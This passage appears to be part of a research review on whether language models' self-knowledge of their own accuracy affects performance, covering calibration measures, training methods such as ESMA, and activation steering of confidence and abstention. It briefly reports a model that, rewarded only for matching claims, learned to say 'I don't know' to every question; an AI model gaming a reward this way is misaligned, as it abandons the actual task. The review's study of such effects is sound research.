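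Real capability scores aren't perfect. In the earlier example, awareness and performance each correlated 0.8 with true capability and had no effect on each other. Adjusting for a score that correlated 0.9 with true capability still left a partial correlation of about 0.25 between them. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse capability scores, with the true effect of awareness on performance set to zero in every row.

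| Correlation of the score with true capability | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 |

Nobody can observe true capability, so nobody knows which row describes a real capability score. There is also some evidence that a single number is the wrong kind of measure. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed how scores vary across many models and found three underlying factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. If an awareness test and a performance test both depend especially on reasoning, adjusting for a general average will leave some of the correlation that reasoning creates between them, and this will look like a link between awareness and performance.

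With only 18 models, the estimate would be too imprecise to interpret anyway. A partial correlation would have to be about 0.48 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so neither the spurious 0.25 in the example nor a real effect of the same size would usually be significant. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.25 reliably would take more than 100 independent models.

The 18 models in AwarenessBench are far from independent. Six come from OpenAI, four from Google and the rest from three other developers, and two of the entries are Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and on. Models from one developer often share data, training methods and ideas about how a model should describe itself. If one company trains its models to admit ignorance and also makes good reasoning models, several points on the scatter plot will support a link between awareness and reasoning when they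 actually reflect that company's choices.

### Finding causal direction in leaderboard data

Some researchers have tried to find causes in much larger tables of results. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists the accuracy of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Many of these models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing base model further. The researchers treat the base model as a common cause of all the capabilities of its fine-tuned versions, and fine-tuning as an intervention. From more than 1,500 models, they infer that general problem-solving improves instruction-following, which improves mathematical reasoning.

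This is a much stronger claim than researchers usually make from such data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that also models hidden capabilities behind leaderboard scores, includes a warning that its model is "purely observational" even where the text refers to capabilities "causing" scores. Jin and colleagues didn't run any new training experiments either, so they rely on added assumptions to infer causal direction from correlations.

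The analysis rests on three assumptions. First, a few hidden capabilities determine the benchmark scores through a linear formula that is the same for every base model. Second, the capabilities influence one another in one fixed order, with no loops, although the strength of each influence can differ between base models. Third, each capability has its own source of variation, largely independent of the others.

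To see how direction could come out of this, suppose the hidden capabilities are awareness *A* and performance *P*, and that awareness drives performance. Among the models descended from base model *k*,

*A* = *e*  
*P* = *w*ₖ*A* + *f*

where *e* and *f* are the independent sources and *w*ₖ is the strength of the effect for that base model. Rearranging the second line gives *f* = *P* − *w*ₖ*A*. So the source behind awareness is always awareness itself, whichever base model a researcher looks at, while the source behind performance is a mixture of the two that changes with *w*ₖ. If performance drove awareness, it would be the other way round. A statistical technique called independent component analysis can estimate the sources separately for each base model, and the researcher can then check which one keeps the same composition throughout. If the effect were equally strong for every base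 model, neither mixture would change and this clue would disappear.

In principle, the method could settle whether awareness drives performance or performance drives awareness, but the data it needs don't exist yet. None of the six benchmarks on the leaderboard tests awareness, and AwarenessBench covers too few models derived from any one base model for the method to give an estimate. Researchers would need to run awareness tests on hundreds of fine-tuned models from several base models.

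Even with the data, some of the assumptions would be hard to defend. The most doubtful is that the sources are independent. Fine-tuning a model on worked mathematics problems may teach it both to solve them and to notice its own errors. Jin and colleagues allow for some dependence between the sources, but they assume it is small. A skilled team with good data might also improve awareness and performance separately, and comparing models with the same base wouldn't remove that common cause. The rule against loops also excludes one of the more plausible possibilities, that practice at mathematics improves error-spotting, which then improves mathematics.

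The awareness tests would also need to suit the method. The knowledge-boundary score multiplies a model's accuracy by how often it claims to know, so it isn't a linear function of hidden capabilities. The hidden capabilities also have to be labeled. Jin and colleagues identify each one by checking which benchmarks and kinds of fine-tuning it is associated with, and if the awareness tests involve a lot of reasoning, a factor labeled "awareness" may be mostly reasoning. A similar problem might already affect the last step of their chain. They point out that solving mathematics problems often requires a model to follow precise formatting, so training in instruction-following could raise a mathematics score partly by making the answers easier to grade.

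It is also unclear how widely Jin and colleagues' causal chain applies. They compared descendants of the eight most common base models. The descendants of five showed roughly the same pattern of scores across benchmarks, and those of the other three were clearly different. The researchers fitted the causal model to descendants of four of the five. Base models could differ even more in awareness, which may depend heavily on how a developer trains a model to talk about itself.

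A team that could fine-tune and test hundreds of models wouldn't need these assumptions. It could randomly assign some models to practice judging their own answers and others to do an equal amount of ordinary practice on the same questions, then compare their performance.

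## Self-knowledge measured and trained apart from accuracy

The knowledge-boundary score in AwarenessBench depends too much on accuracy to show whether self-knowledge affects performance. Psychologists have developed measures that separate people's self-knowledge from their accuracy, and several teams have applied these measures to language models. Some have also trained models to judge their own answers better and then checked whether the answers improved.

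### Accuracy, calibration and sensitivity

Psychologists call answering a question a type-1 task and judging one's own answer a type-2 task. Type-1 accuracy is the share of right answers. The judgement has two separate scores, calibration and type-2 sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

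*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example in which the less accurate of two models has confidence that is a better guide to its mistakes. The first model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the mistakes. The second gets 80% right, and is 95% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong. It is overconfident on average, but its confidence helps a user tell which answers to trust.

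When the model reports only whether it knows an answer, researchers can calculate sensitivity from the share of its right answers that it claimed to know (the hit rate) and the share of its wrong answers that it claimed to know (the false-alarm rate).

*d′*type2 = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

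Suppose a model says "I know" for 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The two *z*-values are 1.28 and −0.25, so their difference, *d′*, is about 1.53. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so *d′* is the same whether the model gets 40% or 80% of the questions right, although its claims match its results 72% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second. A model that always says "I know" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Because *z* is infinite at 100%, researchers have to set both rates slightly lower, and *d′* then comes out at about zero, which indicates no sensitivity.

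Results for commercial models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* show why self-knowledge should be measured separately from accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% right and claimed to know 96.3%. Its claims matched its results on 90.7% of the questions, more than for GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its *d′* was the lowest of the three at 0.68. The published figures imply that it claimed to know about 88% of the questions it got wrong. If it had claimed to know every answer, its claims would have matched its results on 92.7% of the questions, which is higher than its actual rate.

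The formula removes the effect of a model's general readiness to say yes only if confidence varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. Cacioli found that this condition often fails. In Mistral-7B, for example, confidence varied more among right answers. His fitted values imply a *d′* of about 1.23 with a strict cutoff that lets through 16% of the wrong answers, and about 0.79 with a loose one that lets through 84%, although the underlying confidence is the same. Where graded confidence is available, researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

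Neither measure fully removes the influence of task skill, because people's confidence tends to separate their right answers from their wrong ones better on tasks they are good at. Psychologists often correct for this with meta-*d′*. They work out how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings, and compare that with how good the person actually was. The calculation needs a task with two kinds of trial and two possible responses, such as deciding whether dots are moving left or right. It doesn't suit open questions such as "Who painted *The Night Watch*?", which have countless possible answers and no second kind of trial.

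An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used meta-*d′* anyway, treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of trial. Both halves of the ratio then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so it had to be close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. He has since replaced that analysis.

### Holding performance still

A more direct solution is to compare conditions with equal performance. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham did this in consciousness research in 2006. They briefly showed people a shape followed by a mask, a second image that makes the first hard to see. They found two timings at which people identified the shape equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing it. Because identification was equally accurate, it couldn't explain any other difference between the two conditions.

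Lau and Passingham's design for studying conscious sight also suits functional self-knowledge. Researchers would need two versions of a model that answer equally well but differ in how well they judge their answers. They would then have to look for a benefit other than accuracy. If they chose the two versions for their equal accuracy, that equality isn't evidence that self-knowledge has no effect.

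### Does self-knowledge follow accuracy across models?

Cacioli asked four open models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, the settings that control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. That gave him 224,000 answers. As a measure of confidence he used the average log-probability that the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer, so the models never had to describe their confidence. He then calculated what he calls metacognitive efficiency:

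*efficiency* = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

Here *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Efficiency is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it reveals correctness completely.

| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Efficiency on TriviaQA | Efficiency on Natural Questions |
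|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The previous version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the less efficient it was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. That finding came largely from an error in the automatic marking, which often missed right answers inside longer sentences. Some models write much longer answers than others, so the error affected them unequally. Of the answers that human markers judged right, the program missed 53% for one model and 26% for another. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and it fell from first to third in efficiency. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on Natural Questions, the second set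 of questions.

Cacioli no longer claims an inverse link. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, since a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that negative one time in six. In any study of this kind, accuracy and efficiency both depend on the same marking, so a marking error can create a correlation between them. Cacioli warns that the new program still rejects some right answers, more often for some models than for others.

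Varying the temperature changes accuracy within a single model, which a comparison of different models can't do. Higher temperatures made all four models less accurate. Between the settings of 0.3 and 1.0, efficiency changed by less than 0.03 in three of them and by about 0.10 in Llama-3-8B-Base. Performance can therefore fall without self-knowledge falling too. But a higher temperature only makes the choice of words more random and doesn't erase any knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether learning a task also produces self-knowledge.

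### Knowledge of oneself or of the question

A high type-2 sensitivity doesn't prove that a model has information about itself. Suppose a model takes a test of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It labels every easy question as known and every hard one as unknown. Of its 60 correct answers, 45 are to easy questions, so its hit rate is 75%. Of its 40 wrong answers, 5 are to easy questions, so its false-alarm rate is 12.5%. Its *d′* is about 1.82, nearly twice the best result among the three commercial models. But anyone who could tell an obscure question from a famous one could have assigned the same labels.

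Tests that avoid self-reports, such as those by Ackerman, don't remove this problem. He took his approach from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but may turn down a trial they are likely to fail. He tested whether models could use their confidence on factual and reasoning questions, and whether they could anticipate their own answers and act on the prediction. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of both abilities, though these were coarse, varied with the context and seemed to differ in kind from those of people. The probabilities the models assigned to words also suggested an internal signal that could support such judgements.

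These results are hard to explain as a learned habit of sounding modest. But a model can act sensibly on its confidence just by noticing which questions look hard, so the strength of such a test as evidence of self-knowledge depends on how well the experimenter controls for how hard the questions look.

One way to control for it is to compare models with one another. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. If a model has knowledge specific to itself, its confidence should predict its own results better than it predicts another model's.

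On factual questions, the models' answers implied much the same ranking by difficulty. The models differed mainly in where in that ranking they stopped saying yes. For example, one might say yes to the easiest 80% of the questions and another to only the easiest 50%.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. When one model said it could solve a question and the other said it couldn't, the more confident model did better only slightly more often than chance. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the relationship averaged 0.037 on a general-knowledge benchmark adapted from SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

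To see how much of the models' confidence was shared, Moran and Whiting repeated the analysis with the questions shuffled, so that each judgement stayed with its own result but the two models in a pair were judging different questions. The relationship became much stronger on most benchmarks. Anything both models can see in a question cancels out of the comparison only when they judge the same question. The relationship was weak in that case, so nearly all of the useful information in the models' confidence must have been common to both.

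Even the small remainder was simple to explain, because a weak model that usually says no and a strong one that usually says yes will both tend to be right about which does better, whatever the particular question. Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except a set of competition mathematics problems, where it came from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. When Moran and Whiting asked these reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it before reporting the outcome. Confidence obtained this way is useful, but it partly measures mathematical skill.

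In another test, Moran and Whiting chose one representative model for each benchmark (two for SQuAD) and asked it about each question 20 times. They then compared how well its average answer and the consensus of all the models predicted that model's own results.

| Benchmark | Model | AUC of its own confidence | AUC of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (adapted) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
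| SQuAD (adapted) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus did better in six of the seven cases and was practically level in the other. This comparison somewhat favors the consensus, because averaging many models cancels out their individual errors, so the consensus could do better even than a model with some self-knowledge. A better test is whether the model's own confidence adds anything to the consensus, and the results for pairs of models suggest that it adds very little.

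This does not prove that models have no private self-knowledge. The analysis of pairs used one yes-or-no answer per question, and a faint private signal might rarely be strong enough to change that answer. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On the SQuAD benchmark, a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in their results, which leaves fairly little variation specific to one model. Models also seem not to use some of the information in their own written reasoning. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical classifier predicted success better than the model's own verdict did, by counting features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning about its confidence.

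This weakens any causal argument that relies on untrained confidence scores. If more training text makes a model better both at answering questions and at recognising obscure ones, then training text is a common cause of accuracy and "self-knowledge". That "self-knowledge" may not be about the model.

### Training models to judge their own answers

If a model's confidence contains information the model doesn't use, training might help the model use it, and researchers can then see what else changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* introduces a training method called ESMA. It makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the original towards the copies that scored best. Each copy answers a trivia question and says in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if its answer is right and another if its claim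 about knowing matches whether the answer was right.

The experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, were the most informative because the team trained it in several ways. The table includes GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Training | *d′*type2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Points for right answers only | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| Points for matching claims only | 0.65 | 35.7% |
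| ESMA (points for both) | 0.93 | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |

ESMA and GRPO greatly raised sensitivity and left accuracy almost unchanged, which comes close to the performance-matched comparison that Lau and Passingham made in people. The published rates show that ESMA's gain came from the questions the model got wrong. It claimed to know about 50% of these before training and about 23% after. For the questions it got right, the figure stayed at about 58%.

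Some of this gain came from better use of information already present in the model's probabilities. Before training, the model's probability of saying yes had an AUC of 0.67, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.63 under the usual normal-curve assumptions. That is about three times the *d′* of its yes-or-no answers. After training, the AUC was 0.75, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.96. The underlying signal therefore improved less than the yes-or-no answers, whose *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

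The row for right answers only tests the opposite causal direction, from task skill to self-knowledge. Sensitivity barely rose, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, which is too little to show how a large gain would affect sensitivity. Across untrained Qwen2.5 models, *d′* rises with size, from 0.20 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.90 at 14 billion. An older Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored only 0.21, so size can't be the whole explanation.

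In the first attempt to reward only matching claims, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and to say truthfully that it didn't know the answer. The team had to slow the training down to get the result in the table, and accuracy still fell by seven points. Raising awareness alone is therefore difficult in practice, since it can be easier for a model to make its results predictable than to get better at predicting them.

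ESMA raised accuracy in larger models, but better self-knowledge may not be the cause. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 35.7% to 51.2% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 60.7% in the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model also improved from 78.2% to 87.1% on school science questions that weren't part of its training. But ESMA rewards right answers as well as accurate claims about what the model knows, and the team reports no larger model trained on right answers only. GRPO raised the 3-billion model's *d′* from 0.29 to 0.87 while its accuracy slipped from 35.7% to 35.0%. Before training, that model had also scored lower than the smaller model in its family, so it may have known more answers than it was giving. Training that rewards right answers could correct this even if self-knowledge played no part.

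The team's best evidence that ESMA taught the model about itself, rather than about which questions are hard, comes from a test with invented facts. They trained the smallest model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the set from about 1% to 52%. They then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia, and the model's *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, with accuracy almost unchanged. Knowing what people generally find obscure would have helped little, because what the model knew depended on which facts it had studied. It may have recognised questions it had seen before without checking whether it could recall the answers, but that would still be information about its own history, which a model without the same training wouldn't have.

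Methods with a related aim can fail to produce this kind of self-knowledge. The team also tried R-Tuning, which trains a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. It did very well by its own standard, but *d′* fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so the model had become more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right. Training for calibration cut the smallest model's average calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised *d′* only from 0.20 to 0.43. A model can correct most of its overconfidence by lowering its confidence on every answer.

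#### Training on a model's own consistency

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a different source of training data, the consistency of each model's own answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B answer each question repeatedly and measured how often each model gave its most common answer. They converted that consistency into a confidence level, based on how often answers with the same consistency were right. They then trained each model to give its own most common answer with that confidence.

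On new questions from the subjects it was trained on, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC rose by 0.17. For grade-school mathematics, AUC rose from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.76. Accuracy rose by 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant. In medicine, law and a test of common misconceptions, which weren't part of the training, AUC rose by 0.05. The results for Llama were broadly similar.

Steyvers and colleagues expected accuracy to stay the same because the models were trained on their own usual answers, whether or not these were right. The study therefore clearly shows that sensitivity can improve without accuracy. But because the training reinforced those answers, the unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that self-knowledge has no effect.

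Steyvers and colleagues also asked models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training models to give confidence levels didn't reliably improve these comparisons, and training them on comparisons didn't improve their confidence levels. This complicates the idea that the models had learned to know themselves better, because improving one underlying sense of what the model knows should have helped with both tasks. Training on both tasks gave broader gains in GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama became slightly worse at comparisons than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

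A manipulation check should therefore use a form of self-assessment that wasn't part of the training. ESMA passed such a check. When models could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, a format not used in training, the match between declining to answer and being wrong improved at all three main model sizes, from 60% to 78% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

#### What the training teaches

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when it practises predicting its own accuracy. They trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and had each model estimate its chance of success before answering. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they hadn't practised. The two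 figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers took the later estimates from the models' internal activations.

Yax and colleagues compared these estimates with two properties of the model's answers. One was accuracy, meaning the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong:

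*consistency* = 1 − *H*(answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

*H* is again uncertainty, here about which option the model will choose. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is about 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

Although training rewarded the models for predicting their accuracy, on unfamiliar topics they mostly learned to predict how consistently they would answer. For one model trained on medical questions, confidence on new medical topics correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic judged science or medical questions,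 their confidence again tracked consistency. The ability to predict consistency also appeared early in training, while the ability to predict accuracy came later and was limited to questions similar to the training data.

Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to reading one's own state and the second to what an outside observer could learn from watching the model's results. The first ability is a better candidate for self-knowledge, since consistency is a property of the model's own answers. But different models may be inconsistent on the same questions, as Moran and Whiting's results suggest. Showing that this knowledge is private would require a model's confidence to predict its own consistency better than that of other models.

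The distinction also limits how much self-knowledge could help. A model whose confidence tracks the consistency of its answers can detect when those answers vary, but not when it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. If it used that confidence to decide which answers to check, it would skip these consistent errors.

#### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only right answers. Moran and Whiting point out that admitting uncertainty then gets no more reward than a wrong answer, so training favors guessing. They cite Damani and colleagues, among others, for training in which the reward also depends on the model's confidence.

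The simplest reward of this type subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

*reward* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term disappears when the model states its true chance, so honesty pays best. With a 60% chance of being right, an honest model earns 0.36 on average, and one that claims certainty earns 0.20. The reward favours sensitivity as well as calibration, because giving the same confidence to every question costs points whenever the chance of success varies.

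But the model can also raise its reward by being right more often. If it reports its confidence honestly, raising its chance of being right from 60% to 70% lifts its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49. If accuracy improves under such training, the reward for right answers may be responsible. Attributing the improvement to self-knowledge would require an active control, a second model that practices on the same questions just as much but isn't penalized for misplaced confidence.

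### When self-knowledge rises and accuracy doesn't

The training studies show that type-2 sensitivity can more than quadruple while accuracy changes by one point. The correlation between this kind of awareness and performance therefore can't be explained by the two being the same thing, and better self-judgement doesn't automatically produce more right answers.

These results don't show that self-knowledge is useless for performance, because the models had almost no opportunity to use it. In the ESMA experiments, the answer and the claim came from separate conversations, so the claim couldn't influence the answer. Steyvers and colleagues trained their models to keep their usual answers. Yax and colleagues trained additions that could only predict accuracy. A model couldn't answer questions while these were switched on, so the study has no accuracy result to interpret.

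How much self-knowledge helps also depends on the task. Realising that they don't know the capital of Burkina Faso doesn't help someone name it. Self-knowledge would be more useful if they could look up the answer, decline to give one, or, in a calculation, recheck a step they doubted. Accuracy on trivia questions, with one attempt and no help, doesn't measure these benefits. A fair test has to let the model act on its judgement of what it knows, and then compare it with an equally accurate model whose judgement is worse.

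These studies also can't show whether self-knowledge helps a model while it is learning, because the researchers added it to models that had already learned most of what they knew.

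## Changing a model's confidence from inside and watching whether it answers

A model can act on its self-knowledge simply by declining to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline when their confidence is low. They then altered one model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence, to see whether it answered more or fewer questions.

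### Confidence measured before abstaining was possible

The experiment had four phases and used questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A language model wrote three wrong options for each question to make it multiple choice. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options included the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, each model had to choose one of the four options for each of 1,000 questions. The team used the probability the model gave its chosen option as its confidence. Because the raw probabilities were much too high, the team divided the scores behind them by a constant fitted on a separate 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which turns odds of 60 to 1 between two options into odds of less than 3 to 1. Dividing the scores changes how confident the model appears to be, but not which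 option ranks first.

In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1. The team described its decisions with a logistic curve:

*Pr*(abstain) = *σ*((*T* − *C*) / *τ*)

Here *C* is the confidence from Phase 1, *T* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and *τ* is how gradually the chance of abstaining changes around *T*. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. For GPT-4o, *T* was about 0.77 and *τ* about 0.20, so the curve gives a 73% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.57 and a 27% chance at 0.97.

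The option to abstain can't have affected *C*, because the model didn't have that option in Phase 1. But confidence and abstention could both depend on the question. A model might have learned to decline certain topics, for example, and also happen to be less confident about them. The team therefore added other predictors to the formula:

- difficulty, measured as how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders
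- how closely passages from Wikipedia matched the question
- ten numbers summarising the question's content

Confidence had about ten times the effect of the strongest of these, but the controls were fairly coarse. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the fuller description of the questions' content, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions.

Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The team left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

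### Adding confidence to the activations

Phase 2 shows a correlation. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues intervened with activation steering. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds another chosen list, called a steering vector, to these activations, which can change what the model does next. Researchers have used the same technique to change whether a model acts as if it is being tested.

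Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the team used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings are open to researchers.

1. They gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the Phase 2 prompt, and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it answered.
2. They kept only the questions it answered correctly, so that the vector wouldn't reflect a difference between right and wrong answers.
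3. They ranked these by a margin, Gemma's confidence in its best real option minus its confidence in abstaining. From the 75 highest and the 75 lowest they chose 25 each, balanced so that no answer position dominated either group.
4. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low average from the high one. The result was the high-confidence vector, and its negative was the low-confidence vector.
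5. They scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the activations at a given layer, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. The questions and the prompt stayed the same, so steering caused the difference. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain it, because opposite vectors had opposite effects.

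### Did steering change confidence or willingness to answer?

It is harder to tell what the vector changed. It may have altered other factors along with the model's confidence, which would make it what philosophers of science call a "fat-handed" intervention.

One reason for suspicion is that the margin includes confidence in abstaining. The high-confidence group averaged 0.64 confidence in the best real option and 0.12 in abstaining, while the low-confidence group averaged 0.29 and 0.27. The average margins were therefore 0.52 and 0.02, and confidence in abstaining accounted for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference, or 30%. Gemma had answered every question in both groups but had come close to abstaining in the low-confidence group. A vector that points from "almost abstained" to "clearly answered" could reduce abstention even if it carried no information about the chance of being right.

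Kumaran and colleagues explain that they used activations from Phase 2 because a steering vector should come from the same context where it will be applied. They wanted to capture the confidence Gemma was using to decide whether to answer. This is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but the vector still overlaps with the outcome.

The team also found that high-confidence steering raised confidence in the real options and lowered confidence in abstaining. This is a weak manipulation check because the five probabilities must add up to 1, so a fall in one raises the others. Before steering, Gemma's average confidence was 0.37 in its best real option and 0.25 in abstaining. Suppose a vector only reduced the probability of abstaining to 0.05. The four real options would then share 0.95 instead of 0.75, and confidence in the best one would rise from 0.37 to about 0.47, even though Gemma's preferences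 among the four hadn't changed. A better check would recalculate confidence over the four real options alone, as the team did when they compared Phases 1 and 2.

Steering worked best around layer 31, roughly halfway through the network, which is some evidence against such a simple effect on the abstain option. It suggests that steering altered something Gemma uses to reach its decision, though that could still be a general willingness to answer.

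#### The mediation analysis

The team used mediation analysis to study how steering produced its effect. This method estimates how much an intervention changes an intermediate step, and how much that step changes the outcome when the intervention is held fixed. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect through that step. The team considered two steps, a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options and a change in policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

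| Route from steering to abstention | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Through the shift in confidence | −0.55 |
| Through the change in policy | −0.22 |
| Direct, through neither | −0.32 |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 |

The effects are changes in the log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering. The team attributes 67.1% of the total effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change in policy. These percentages aren't shares of a whole, because the effects of the three routes add up to −1.09, a third more than the total. The team notes that this can happen with a logistic curve.

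A more serious difficulty is that the first step is almost the same thing as the outcome. The team measured the first step as the change in the margin between Gemma's confidence in its best real option and its confidence in abstaining. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever this margin was below zero. It is therefore almost true by definition that steering reduced abstention by raising the margin.

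The result was similar when the team controlled for question difficulty, with 71.0% of the effect passing through confidence. That control can't address this problem, because the margin determines whether Gemma abstains however hard the question is.

#### A vector built without the option to abstain

A follow-up study avoids part of the overlap. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B answer questions and rate its confidence before it was told that it could later withhold the answers. The vector contrasted activations recorded immediately after the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models evaluate an answer while producing it, even when nobody asks for a rating.

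Kumaran also removed the part of the vector that overlapped with a vector built from the answer probabilities. When Gemma later had to choose between showing its answer to a user and saying "I don't know", low-confidence steering made it abstain more often. High-confidence steering had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of the questions to begin with. So steering affects abstention even when confidence in abstaining isn't used to build the vector.

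But it is doubtful that this vector represents Gemma's estimate of being right. Using the activations just after an answer, a simple classifier predicted with an AUC of 0.94 whether Gemma would later withhold that answer. Another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. The two classifiers used almost unrelated directions in the activations. A vector that separates high from low ratings could therefore mostly represent how ready Gemma is to keep an answer rather than withhold it.

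Similarly, the ratings themselves predicted whether a model would abstain better than whether it was right. The AUC was on average 0.16 higher for abstention across eight models and several sets of questions. This difference could arise if a model simply abstained whenever a noisy estimate of its accuracy fell below a threshold, so Kumaran removed everything in the ratings that the answer probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason at length before answering, what remained still predicted abstention (a median AUC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports the view that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of accuracy, as long as the answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about its chance of being right.

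#### The general limits of steering

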